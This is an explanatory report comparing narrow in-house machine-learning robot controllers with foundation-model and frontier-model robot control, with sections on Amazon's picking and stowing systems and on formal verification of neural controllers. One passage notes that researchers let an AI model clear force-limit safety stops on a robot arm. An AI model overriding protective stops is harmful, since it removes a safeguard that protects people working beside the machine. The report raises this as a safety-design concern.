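# Robots run by narrow in-house machine learning and robots run by foundation models: safety, verifiability and competitiveness

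## What the two approaches are

Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. A growing number rely on machine learning instead. They run a policy, a function that is fitted to data and turns camera images, joint positions and other sensor readings into the robot's next movement. A company can train a narrow policy for a single job, using only data from that job. Or it can start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a great variety of data, and use it as it is or adapt it to its robot.

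The choice between the two approaches affects how a robot fails, what anyone can prove about it, what it costs and who owns the valuable part. In *Physical AI*, a February 2026 primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2026) judged that robots still did best on the discrete tasks their makers designed them for, and failed when they had to adapt. Nine months later, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reported that a general AI model had steered a robot arm at Apple through twelve tabletop tasks without training on any of them. Tabletop tasks in a laboratory are very different from work on a loading dock, though, so the two approaches have to be compared job by job.

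### One pile of parcels

Suppose the job is to take parcels one at a time from a jumbled pile and put them in a bin. Amazon's Robin robots do almost exactly this, except that they set each parcel on a small mobile robot. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) lays out the steps. A camera looks down on the pile, and a neural network divides the image into separate parcels and labels the material of each. Other software proposes candidate picks, each consisting of a contact point, an angle for the tool and a choice of suction cups. For every candidate it computes a short list of measurements, such as the height of the parcel, the flatness of its surface and the number of cups that would touch it. A small model converts those measurements into a probability that the pick will succeed. Amazon trained that model on about 394,000 past picks.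 The software then goes down the ranked list, checks whether the arm can reach each pick without hitting anything, and executes the first one that passes. With $s$ for the scene, $a$ for a candidate pick, $\phi(s,a)$ for the measurements and $F$ for the trained model, the robot carries out

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \text{feasible picks}} F(\phi(s,a)).$$

Only the image network and $F$ are trained. Engineers wrote the rest, and when a pick fails they can often find the cause in the measurements. They also tried a network that predicts success directly from the pixels, but it brought no significant improvement.

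A robot foundation model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the parcels in the bin", outputs a short burst of arm and gripper movements, and then repeats the cycle with fresh images. It doesn't use the list of candidates, and nobody specifies what makes a good pick. X Square Robot (2026), a Shenzhen manufacturer, livestreamed its WALL-B foundation model handling a parcel pile of this kind. The arm picked parcels, flipped them, smoothed soft packaging and turned labels towards the scanner. The company reported a rate of 1,816 parcels an hour and over 98% accuracy.

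The newest option uses general AI models that were not built for robots. Bagherieh and colleagues connected such models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to robot arms through a harness, which is software that passes camera images to the model, runs the code it writes and carries out its motion commands. Given the parcel pile, the model would write a few lines of code to measure the top parcel, send the gripper there, receive a new image and try another grasp if the parcel had slipped. This approach needs no demonstrations, but it is slow because the arm stands still while the model works out the next step.

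### Layers of control

A robot's software has layers, and the policy is usually in the middle. A task planner above it turns a goal, such as "clear the pile", into steps, such as "pick up the padded envelope next". A simple loop is enough for planning parcel handling, but a kitchen robot's planner may itself be a large model, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) places that model above the models that produce motor commands.

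Below the policy, a motion controller turns each requested movement into commands for the motors. It measures where the joints are, compares that with where they should be, and corrects the difference. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, says a common industrial loop of this kind runs at around 1,000 cycles a second. Policies are slower. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, allowed 40 milliseconds for each round of sensing, computing and moving, or 25 rounds a second.

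This lower layer can change the outcome. Jayaraj describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its legs on the mirrored left turn. The code was symmetric, but the legs loaded the body differently. Smoothing a command can also cause problems, because the smoothed movement may reach the point of contact too late. A supplier's results on one arm are therefore weaker evidence of how the same policy will perform on another.

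Safety functions are the parts of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The usual example is a protective stop, which halts the arm when somebody steps into its cell. VerWey's parts list for an industrial robot separates the safety PLC, a small dedicated computer, from the main controller. This separation lets engineers design the stop to work the same way whatever the policy outputs.

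Many stops lack this independence. In the Apple experiments, the arm's controller halted the motion when it estimated that the force was too high, but the researchers gave the AI model a function for clearing the fault and continuing. That is sensible in a laboratory where the arm handles bowls and blocks, but anyone working beside the arm would want at least one stop that the model cannot clear.

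### Learning from people and from simulation

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded image is close to the recorded movement. Learning a single task can take little data. ACT, one of the policies in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, can do sub-millimetre work with two arms after about ten minutes of demonstrations. However, a small error puts the gripper somewhere no demonstrator put it, and because the policy has no example to follow there, its next error tends to be larger. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of straying at each step, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without straying ($0.99^{100}$). ACT reduces the problem by outputting short sequences of movements, which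 leaves fewer points at which it can go wrong. DAgger reduces it by adding demonstrations of how to correct the policy's errors.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. An engineer might give a point for each parcel in the bin and take one away for each parcel on the floor. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. This takes a huge number of attempts, so engineers usually run them in simulation, which is faster. Agility Robotics trained the whole-body controller of its humanoid robot Digit for decades of simulated time in several days, according to Jayaraj. But simulated friction, motors and cameras differ from real ones. Developers vary them at random during training so that the policy copes with a range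 of conditions, but the factory floor still produces variations that nobody simulated. Developers have trained walking robots in simulation for years. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for NVIDIA, which supplies simulation software, reports that researchers now use it for aligning gears and connecting cables too.

Amazon's pick model learned from a log of picks and their outcomes, rather than by either of these methods. Amazon had this log because its robots were already doing the job with hand-written rules. A company without a working fleet has no such log.

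### Narrow policies, robot models and general models

A narrow policy is trained only on data for the one task or family of movements it covers. ACT is a clear example. Zhang and colleagues trained it within hours on one graphics card, while two of the larger models in their comparison took more than two weeks on two cards.

A robot foundation model first learns from many robot tasks, a stage called pretraining. Its developer or buyer may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from the target job. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main families and reports that both typically need fine-tuning for a new task. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model of images and text and adds robot actions as an output. The openly available OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned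 from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. A world-action model, or WAM, builds on a model that generates video and predicts both what the robot should do and how the scene will change. For the parcel pile, it would output the lift and a forecast of the pile afterward.

A general frontier model, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, is not specifically a robot model, but it can play a small or large part in controlling a robot. In some systems it chooses from a set of ready-made skills, and in others it writes a control program beforehand and takes no further part. Bagherieh and colleagues use the term "agentic manipulation policy" only for systems in which the model keeps commanding the arm throughout the task. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) classifies these systems by what the model outputs, from hints for a separately trained policy, through programs and geometric guides,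 to commands for individual joints.

"Direct control" of a robot by a general model still relies on motion software that engineers wrote. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), a GPT Astra model attempted 20 simulated tasks, three times each. It succeeded 20.0% of the time when it commanded the joints directly, and did substantially better when conventional software calculated the joint angles from a target position for the gripper. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on physical arms and found that they could do a variety of tasks, but were not precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

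Researchers use "specialist" in contradictory ways. Bagherieh and colleagues apply it to VLAs and WAMs because those models exist only to control robots, and Du and colleagues also write of "specialized" VLAs and WAMs. Zhang and colleagues instead call single-task ACT the specialist and the VLAs generalists. A reader who applies one paper's "generalists beat specialists" to another paper may therefore get the result backwards. In this report, VLAs and WAMs count as robot foundation models, and "specialist" appears only in "fine-tuned specialist", meaning a pretrained model trained further for one task. "Foundation model" is also a loose term. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) applies it to Digit's controller, which is a narrow policy by the definitions above because it has fewer than a million parameters and handles one family of movements.

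### Three meanings of "local"

"Locally developed" runs together how broad a model is, who trained it and where it runs. These vary independently.

A foundation model with broad training can be fine-tuned for a single task. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a robot tucks transparent accessory bags into cardboard packages. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how engineers fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the US company Physical Intelligence, for that one station, using 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours, of data collected on site. Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company, also uses a VLA for paying customers, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company aims for accuracy on specific tasks first and generality later.

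A model's size is a poor guide to the range of tasks it can do. Gradient Flow's *Foundation Models in Robotics* describes DeepFleet, a large Amazon model that forecasts the movements of warehouse robots but cannot pick up objects. The case for specialising may also weaken. Physical Intelligence claims that its general π0.7 model matches its earlier fine-tuned specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

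"In-house" means that the organisation that builds or operates the robot developed and tested its model. ABB's *Robotic Parcel Inductor*, a ready-made narrow system for one job, is in-house for ABB but bought in for a parcel company that installs it. X Square also makes robots, but its own model is a general one. ABB claims up to 1,500 picks an hour with more than 99.5% picking accuracy. At face value, that is fewer than eight errors an hour, compared with as many as 36 in X Square's demonstration. The two companies may well be counting different things, and neither figure comes from an independent test.

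Either kind of model can run on site or on a remote server, depending on the hardware and network. Physical Intelligence publishes models that, according to Jayaraj, need a little over 8 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, so a warehouse can run an outside supplier's general model on a computer beside the arm. (Full fine-tuning takes 70 gigabytes.) A company could also train its own narrow model and run it on a rented server, but the arm would have no policy if the connection failed.

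### Testing, proving and certifying

"We tested it", "we proved it" and "it has a certificate" are different claims about the parcel robot.

Testing, or evaluation, uses trials to estimate how often a robot succeeds. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, compared two versions of Amazon's pick software over a million picks each, in test cells that resembled the real ones. The newer version cut missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%. This is strong evidence about missed picks in similar cells with similar parcels. The rate could change if there is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, such as a new kind of slippery packaging.

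Trials are much weaker evidence about rare events. If a million picks pass without an injury, and the picks are independent, we can only be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. Robin robots handled up to five million parcels a day in 2023, and at that volume a rate of three in a million would mean 15 injuries a day.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. For the parcel robot, an engineer might prove that for every joint position and speed within the arm's limits, the next command keeps the gripper inside the cell. In symbols, $\pi(x) \in S$ for all $x \in X$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $X$ the stated range of inputs and $S$ the set of commands that keep the gripper inside. The proof would not show that any parcel reaches the bin, and it would not cover a faulty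 sensor that misreports the arm's position. It also requires someone to define $X$ precisely, which is easy for joint angles and very hard for "all camera images of parcels".

Certification is an independent body's finding that a product meets a named standard or legal requirement. A certifier could find that the parcel robot's protective stop meets the relevant machine-safety standard. That finding would cover only the stop, so it would remain valid even if the policy dropped one parcel in five.

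## Small learned controllers and what can be proved about them

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example of a learned controller small enough to analyse mathematically. It uses readings about its own aircraft and an approaching one to advise whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

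Unlike a lookup table, a network has no individual entries that an engineer can inspect to see whether they are sensible. Earlier certification work had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of simulations leaves untested inputs between them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to check all the inputs in a stated range at once.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

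Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (carry on) and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The developers divided two other quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, into steps and trained a separate network for each combination, which gave 45 networks.

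Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, in six layers. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative.

Katz and colleagues specified ten properties and used their tool, Reluplex, to search for inputs that would violate them. Two of the properties say that the networks should never output "clear of conflict" in certain cases where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, in 7.8 hours for one property and 3.5 hours for the other. Another property caps the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the tool timed out on the remaining four. It also timed out on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

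If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, one Reluplex search found an input for which the network did neither. Signs of this discrepancy with the original table had already appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

Another failure turned out to be a fault in the property being tested, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after they advise a turn, "clear of conflict" can score worst even with nothing nearby. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. People have to decide whether a property describes what they want, because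 the solver can't check that.

Even the successful proofs cover only the advice the controller gives. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew, but acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a correct answer.

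### A proof by hand

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how such a proof works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose $y$ is the speed of a robot joint and must never exceed 3. Does the network keep $y$ within this limit for every input?

Interval bounds check the property with little computation by tracking the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and the second has the same range. Adding the two maximums gives $y \le 4$, which is above the limit, so the method neither proves the property nor finds a violation. The bound is loose because it allows both ReLUs to reach 2 together, although the first reaches 2 only at $x_2 = 1$ and the second only at $x_2 = -1$.

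The exact way is to split the problem according to which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass on a positive value:

| Active ReLUs | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Only the first | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| Only the second | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In each case the output is a linear formula, so its largest value is at a corner of the region and is easy to find. The four cases cover every possible input, so the maximum is 2 and the limit of 3 holds. If the limit had been 1, the same work would have produced a counterexample, since the output is 2 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

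Checking a ReLU network is hard because there are so many cases. Each ReLU can be on or off, so $n$ of them give up to $2^n$ combinations. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues showed how to rewrite any 3-SAT problem, a famously hard type of logic puzzle, as a ReLU network with a property to check. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

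Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case, because most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never arise. If $x_1$ in the example lies between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5, both ReLUs are always active, so neither needs splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether the rest were active.

Modern tools start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. For example, splitting the range of $x_2$ at zero limits the first ReLU to at most 1 when $x_2$ is negative and the second to at most 1 when $x_2$ is positive. The interval bound drops from 4 to 3 in both halves, which is just enough to prove the property without examining the ReLUs individually.

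### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual contest. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. There is no reason to expect the same rate on networks from industry, since entrants vote on which sets of questions go into the main track, and whoever proposes a set also chooses its time limits.

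The tools make mistakes too. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. The organisers would eventually like tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, but they don't require this yet.

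The contest's networks vary enormously in size, and so do the questions about them.

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The aircraft stays stable in a stated region |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system never leaves its safe states |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right in stated situations |
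| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes to a picture |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label survives a tiny camera movement |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label survives changes to some or all pixels |

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 540,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network and 50 times as many as VGG16. The contest's vision transformers are a more relevant comparison, because VLAs are also built from transformers. OpenVLA is roughly 90,000 times their size, and their designers had already removed layers and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify.

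The difficulty of verification depends on the range of inputs a property covers as well as on parameter count. VGG16 can be in the contest because each of its properties covers only small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to one pixel. The control tasks have tiny networks, but their properties must hold across the entire range of states. A robot maker would want that wider guarantee for a large network, and nothing in the contest comes close to it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues called the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and the 2026 report repeats the description.

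### Proofs that a controller keeps a robot stable

ACAS Xu's properties concern one output at a time. A robot that balances needs a guarantee about what happens over many steps, because each command changes the state from which the next one starts. The usual way to get it is a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height is zero at the bottom, positive everywhere else and falls at every step, the ball must be heading for the bottom. For a robot with state $x$ and next state $x'$, the conditions are

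$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \;\text{ and }\; V(x')<V(x) \quad \text{for } x \neq 0.$$

In one of the simplest cases, a robot leans from upright by an amount $x$, and a motor command $u$ changes the lean to $x' = x + bu$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor. A controller that commands $u = -0.6x$ gives $x' = 0.4x$ when $b = 1$. With $V(x) = x^2$, each step shrinks $V$ to 16% of its previous value, so the robot returns to upright from any starting lean.

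If someone entered the wrong gear ratio and the real $b$ is 4, the lean becomes $x' = -1.4x$, and the robot swings further with every correction until it falls over. The proof was correct, but for a robot with a different gear ratio. An engineer can guard against such errors by proving the property for a range of motors. For example, the lean shrinks by at least a fifth at each step for any $b$ between 0.5 and 3. But the proof then has to cover variation in $b$ as well, and a real robot has many such quantities.

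With a learned controller, researchers usually train a second network to serve as $V$ and then have to prove that the conditions hold everywhere in some region. High accuracy on a set of test points isn't enough, as *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) proved the conditions for an inverted pendulum (a rod balanced on its end) and a vehicle-style path-following task. They first trained the controller to imitate a conventional one and then trained it jointly with $V$. Some of their designs for $V$ are positive by construction, so only the last condition has to be checked.

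To check that $V$ falls, they divided the region into boxes and had a solver find the largest possible rise in $V$ in each. If that value is negative in every box, $V$ falls throughout the region. The state could still step out of the region while $V$ is falling, so they certified a smaller set, in which $V$ is below its lowest value just outside the region. Leaving the region from this set would require $V$ to rise. They also left out a small area around the balance point, where the fall in $V$ is too slight to check reliably. The proof therefore guarantees that the pendulum gets close to upright and stays close, but not that it settles exactly upright.

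In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use the splitting method from the worked example. Their program lists every region in which the same ReLUs are active and checks each region separately. In one example, a network with eight ReLUs divides a two-dimensional state space into 16 regions, ten of which violate the conditions. The program feeds the violations back into training and repeats the cycle until none are left. They report that it lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. They also proved that checking such a network is as hard in the worst case as the problem Katz and colleagues analysed, so faster programs will raise the limit on what can be checked but won't remove it.

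These systems are small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) presents a formally verified controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system whose state consists of three numbers. The systems in the contest's control tasks have between two and six state variables. For the quadrotor, the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, because the tools can handle the network more easily. A proof then covers only the approximation, and someone still has to show that it is close enough to the aircraft. But in 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN reported that a new technique had cut the running time of Lyapunov proofs by more than half.

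### Digit's walking controller

Digit's whole-body controller is also narrow and small, with under a million parameters. According to Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, other software supplies target positions for the hands and torso, and the controller moves the whole body to reach them, taking steps when necessary. The controller is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries memory from one moment to the next, so the same joint readings can lead to different commands depending on what happened just before.

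Agility trained the controller by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. It picked targets at random from the whole space that Digit can reach and rewarded the controller for getting the robot's hands close to them. Many developers instead have their robots copy recordings of human movement, but these contain few examples of reaching to the limits of a person's range, because people rarely do it. Agility also trained the controller to go to a position, while most walking controllers learn to match a speed. Going to a position is harder to learn, but a controller given only a target speed won't bring the robot back to its place after a shove.

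Reaching the targets in simulation is only useful if the skill survives the move to a real robot. One way to improve the odds is to make the simulator accurate, and Agility Robotics' *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* describes modelling the robot in as much detail as possible. The other is domain randomisation, the random variation of simulated conditions that the first section mentioned. At the start of each attempt, the computer draws new physical constants, such as the weight of a limb or the delay in a motor. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best average score over all the draws,

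$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\big|\, \pi, \xi\big] \Big],$$

where $\xi$ is one set of constants, $P$ is the range from which the computer draws them, and the inner sum is the score from the first section. If the real robot behaves like one of the draws, or something between them, the policy has a good chance of working straight away.

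In the leaning-robot example, domain randomisation would mean training with many random values of $b$ between 0.5 and 3. The proof covered every value in that range, while training optimises average performance, which can hide failures under rare combinations of constants. If five constants vary independently and the robot falls only when each is in its worst tenth, it falls in one draw out of 100,000, which barely affects the average score. Jayaraj recommends measuring friction and motor response on the real machine to choose the range of constants better, but adds that these measurements become outdated as the robot's parts wear in use.

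Agility says it trained Digit with random targets but doesn't say whether it also randomised the physics. It reports that the controller worked on the real robot without further training, and its evidence is a series of demonstrations. Digit shopped for groceries at an NVIDIA conference, with an object detector supplying the targets. It also picked up very heavy objects, and reached for positions supplied by Google's Gemini. These demonstrations are impressive for a network of this size, but the company gives no count of trials or falls, so readers can't estimate how often the robot falls.

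Agility does not claim a proof either, which is unsurprising given the size of Digit's state. The robot has 28 degrees of freedom (Velagapudi, 2024, *How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab*). Each has a position and a speed, so the state has at least 56 numbers, not counting the network's memory. If a proof divided every number's range into ten parts, a pendulum, which has two numbers, would need 100 boxes, a six-number system would need a million, and Digit would need $10^{56}$. More efficient tools avoid checking most of the boxes, but for Digit they would have to avoid nearly all of them.

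Walking also breaks the assumptions behind some of the proofs. Yarbrough and colleagues require the equations of motion to change smoothly, but when Digit's foot lands, the leg switches from swinging freely to carrying weight, and in simple models of the impact the speeds jump instantly. Agility calls the controller an "always on" safety layer. Keeping a heavy robot upright does matter for safety, but the claim rests on engineering and testing, and Digit relies on a separate system to detect people and stop.

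### Does narrow mean verifiable?

People who favour narrow models often say that these can be verified and large general ones can't. This is partly true, because a narrow policy needs fewer parameters, sometimes takes only a handful of physical measurements as input, and may have a task simple enough that an engineer can write down what it must never do. ACAS Xu had all three features.

Some of the advantage, though, comes from building the controller in-house rather than from keeping it narrow. When a search finds a counterexample, whoever trained the network can retrain it and search again. They can also choose a design that is easy to verify, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli did. A company that buys a finished narrow controller may not be able to do either. Retraining a model of any size also changes its parameters, so the old proof no longer applies.

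Most narrow policies in use have no proof behind them. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that most learning-based controllers lack formal guarantees of stability. Digit's controller is an example. A policy that does a single job can still have to control a complicated body or take camera images as input.

The camera is the harder obstacle to a proof. Suppose the property is "if a person is in the image, the arm stops". The second half is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images with a person in them. People can be crouching, half hidden behind a pallet or wearing a reflective vest. Shrinking the network doesn't help, because those images would still be undefined. One could use a second network to define "person", but then that network's mistakes would be built into the property being proved.

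Researchers instead prove something narrower. They take one correctly labelled picture and prove that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount, often 1/255 of the full brightness range. This helps with slight sensor noise but covers very little of what a robot meets in a warehouse. If the person in the picture takes one step, many pixels change by far more than that, and the proof no longer applies. The contest's indoor-recognition questions do cover camera movement, but only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

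Even these small guarantees reduce accuracy, and a warehouse robot with a wider guarantee would recognise fewer things. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be provable on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The standard-width network trained for changes of 2/255 labelled 84% of the test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable for 66%. For changes of 8/255, the figures dropped to 57% and 35%.

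Another approach replaces the camera in the proof with an image generator. One set of contest questions concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Researchers trained a generator to draw the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the controller, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A tool can check every value of those four inputs. But the proof covers only views the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a fuel truck on the taxiway if the generator never draws one.

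For the same reason, a narrow policy that works from camera images, such as ACT, gains much less from being narrow than ACAS Xu did. Amazon's parcel-picking software falls between the two. Its small model works from a short list of measurements, so an engineer could reasonably ask for a proof that, other things being equal, an extra suction cup on the parcel never lowers the predicted chance of success. But an image network supplies some of those measurements, and the proof would take them as given.

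A large general model can also have a provable property, provided the property doesn't depend on what the model has learned. If a few lines of conventional code cap every speed command at 0.25 metres a second, no command above that speed reaches the motors, whether the network has 13,000 parameters or 7 billion. An engineer can verify the cap by checking those lines, without analysing the network. Even with the cap, the arm could still put the wrong parcel in the bin or push slowly against someone's hand.

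## Warehouse picking with models built in-house

The evidence for Amazon's warehouse robots comes from results counted over very large numbers of attempts, not from proof. The company has more than a million robots, but only thousands are arms that handle goods, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Most of the others carry shelves and carts.

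*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts individual products on storage shelves. Workers at the company do this job, called stowing, by hand more than 14 billion times a year. Individual products are harder to handle than the parcels Robin sorts, because a single warehouse can hold more than a million different ones and the robot has only approximate weights and dimensions for them.

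### How the stowing robot works

The shelves are fabric pods, four-sided bookcases divided into bins. Mobile robots carry the pods to a workstation. Elastic bands across each bin stop items from falling out on the way, but they also obscure the contents and block the robot arm. A person checks each incoming product for damage, takes out anything the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and loads the rest onto a conveyor. The workstation stores up to 32 products in a wall of slots. When a pod arrives, the software can choose from up to 52 bins for them.

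First, four pairs of cameras photograph the pod, and neural networks outline the bins and items and estimate their depth. Amazon trained the networks on synthetic images and then on hand-labelled photographs to estimate what lies behind the bands. Hand-written rules then calculate how much room each bin could offer. One rule subtracts the items' combined width from the bin's width, assuming that the arm can push the items together. If a robot made the last stow in that bin, the software instead uses the gap that the arm measured by pushing.

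The next step is to predict which stow will succeed. The software lists the feasible combinations of item, bin and method of insertion. The basic version prefers the methods that have worked most often and puts the largest item in the smallest gap that will take it. A newer version uses boosted decision trees, a small model made of many simple branching rules, to predict the probability $p$ that an attempt will succeed. It also predicts how long the attempt will take, $t_s$ if it succeeds and $t_f$ if it fails. If the robot has stowed $N$ items in $T$ seconds, its expected rate after the attempt is

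$$p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_s} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_f}.$$

The software favours the combination with the highest value. If the robot has been slow so far, perhaps because the pods are nearly full, a failed attempt carries a smaller penalty, so the formula favours riskier stows.

The arm always starts at the same conveyor and finishes in front of one of a limited set of bins, so Amazon computes about 300,000 paths in advance. During a stow, the motion planner retrieves a suitable path and adjusts it slightly, which takes milliseconds. Meanwhile, a second machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way.

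The robot switches to force control at the bin. Its gripper has a thin aluminium plank that slides in next to the items and pushes them aside. A controller running 500 times a second keeps the pushing force at a set level and keeps the plank on its planned path in every other direction. If the gap is still too narrow, the robot returns the product to the wall. Otherwise, small conveyor belts inside the jaws feed the product into the bin. If the jaws fail to close afterwards, the product is stuck, and the belts run backwards to retrieve it.

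The robot uses learned models only for perception and, in the newer version, for predicting success and timing. None of them outputs a movement directly. Engineers wrote the rest of the software and built hardware that removes much of the difficulty. A person holds the bands back with one hand and slides the product in against its neighbours with the other. The robot has a separate tool for each part of that job, so it never has to use one product to push another.

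### What happened in 100,000 attempts

The robots had made over 500,000 stows in one warehouse when the paper came out. Hudson and colleagues analysed the latest 100,000 attempts, using the basic version of the success prediction, and people checked every outcome.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
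| Not stowed, product still in gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Pushing items aside also takes longer. At the paper's average times, a robot that used only free space would stow about 290 products an hour, and one that always had to push would stow about 156. But free space runs out, and changing the pod takes about six seconds. A pod that leaves without a new product wastes at least 12 seconds.

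In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 products an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor, although Inbound Logistics' *Enter* describes the robot as slightly faster than the average person. The newer success prediction raised the rate by 6% in a randomised test at one workstation, from 307.6 to 326 an hour (the paper's text gives about 7%). Both rates are far above the March average, so the conditions must have differed, but a 6% gain on 224 would give about 237, which is still below the human average.

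The robot can still be useful without matching people at every bin. People are slowest at the lowest bins, where they crouch, and at the highest, where they need a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster overall and could stop using the ladders. The accident records discussed later address whether robots reduce warehouse injuries in practice.

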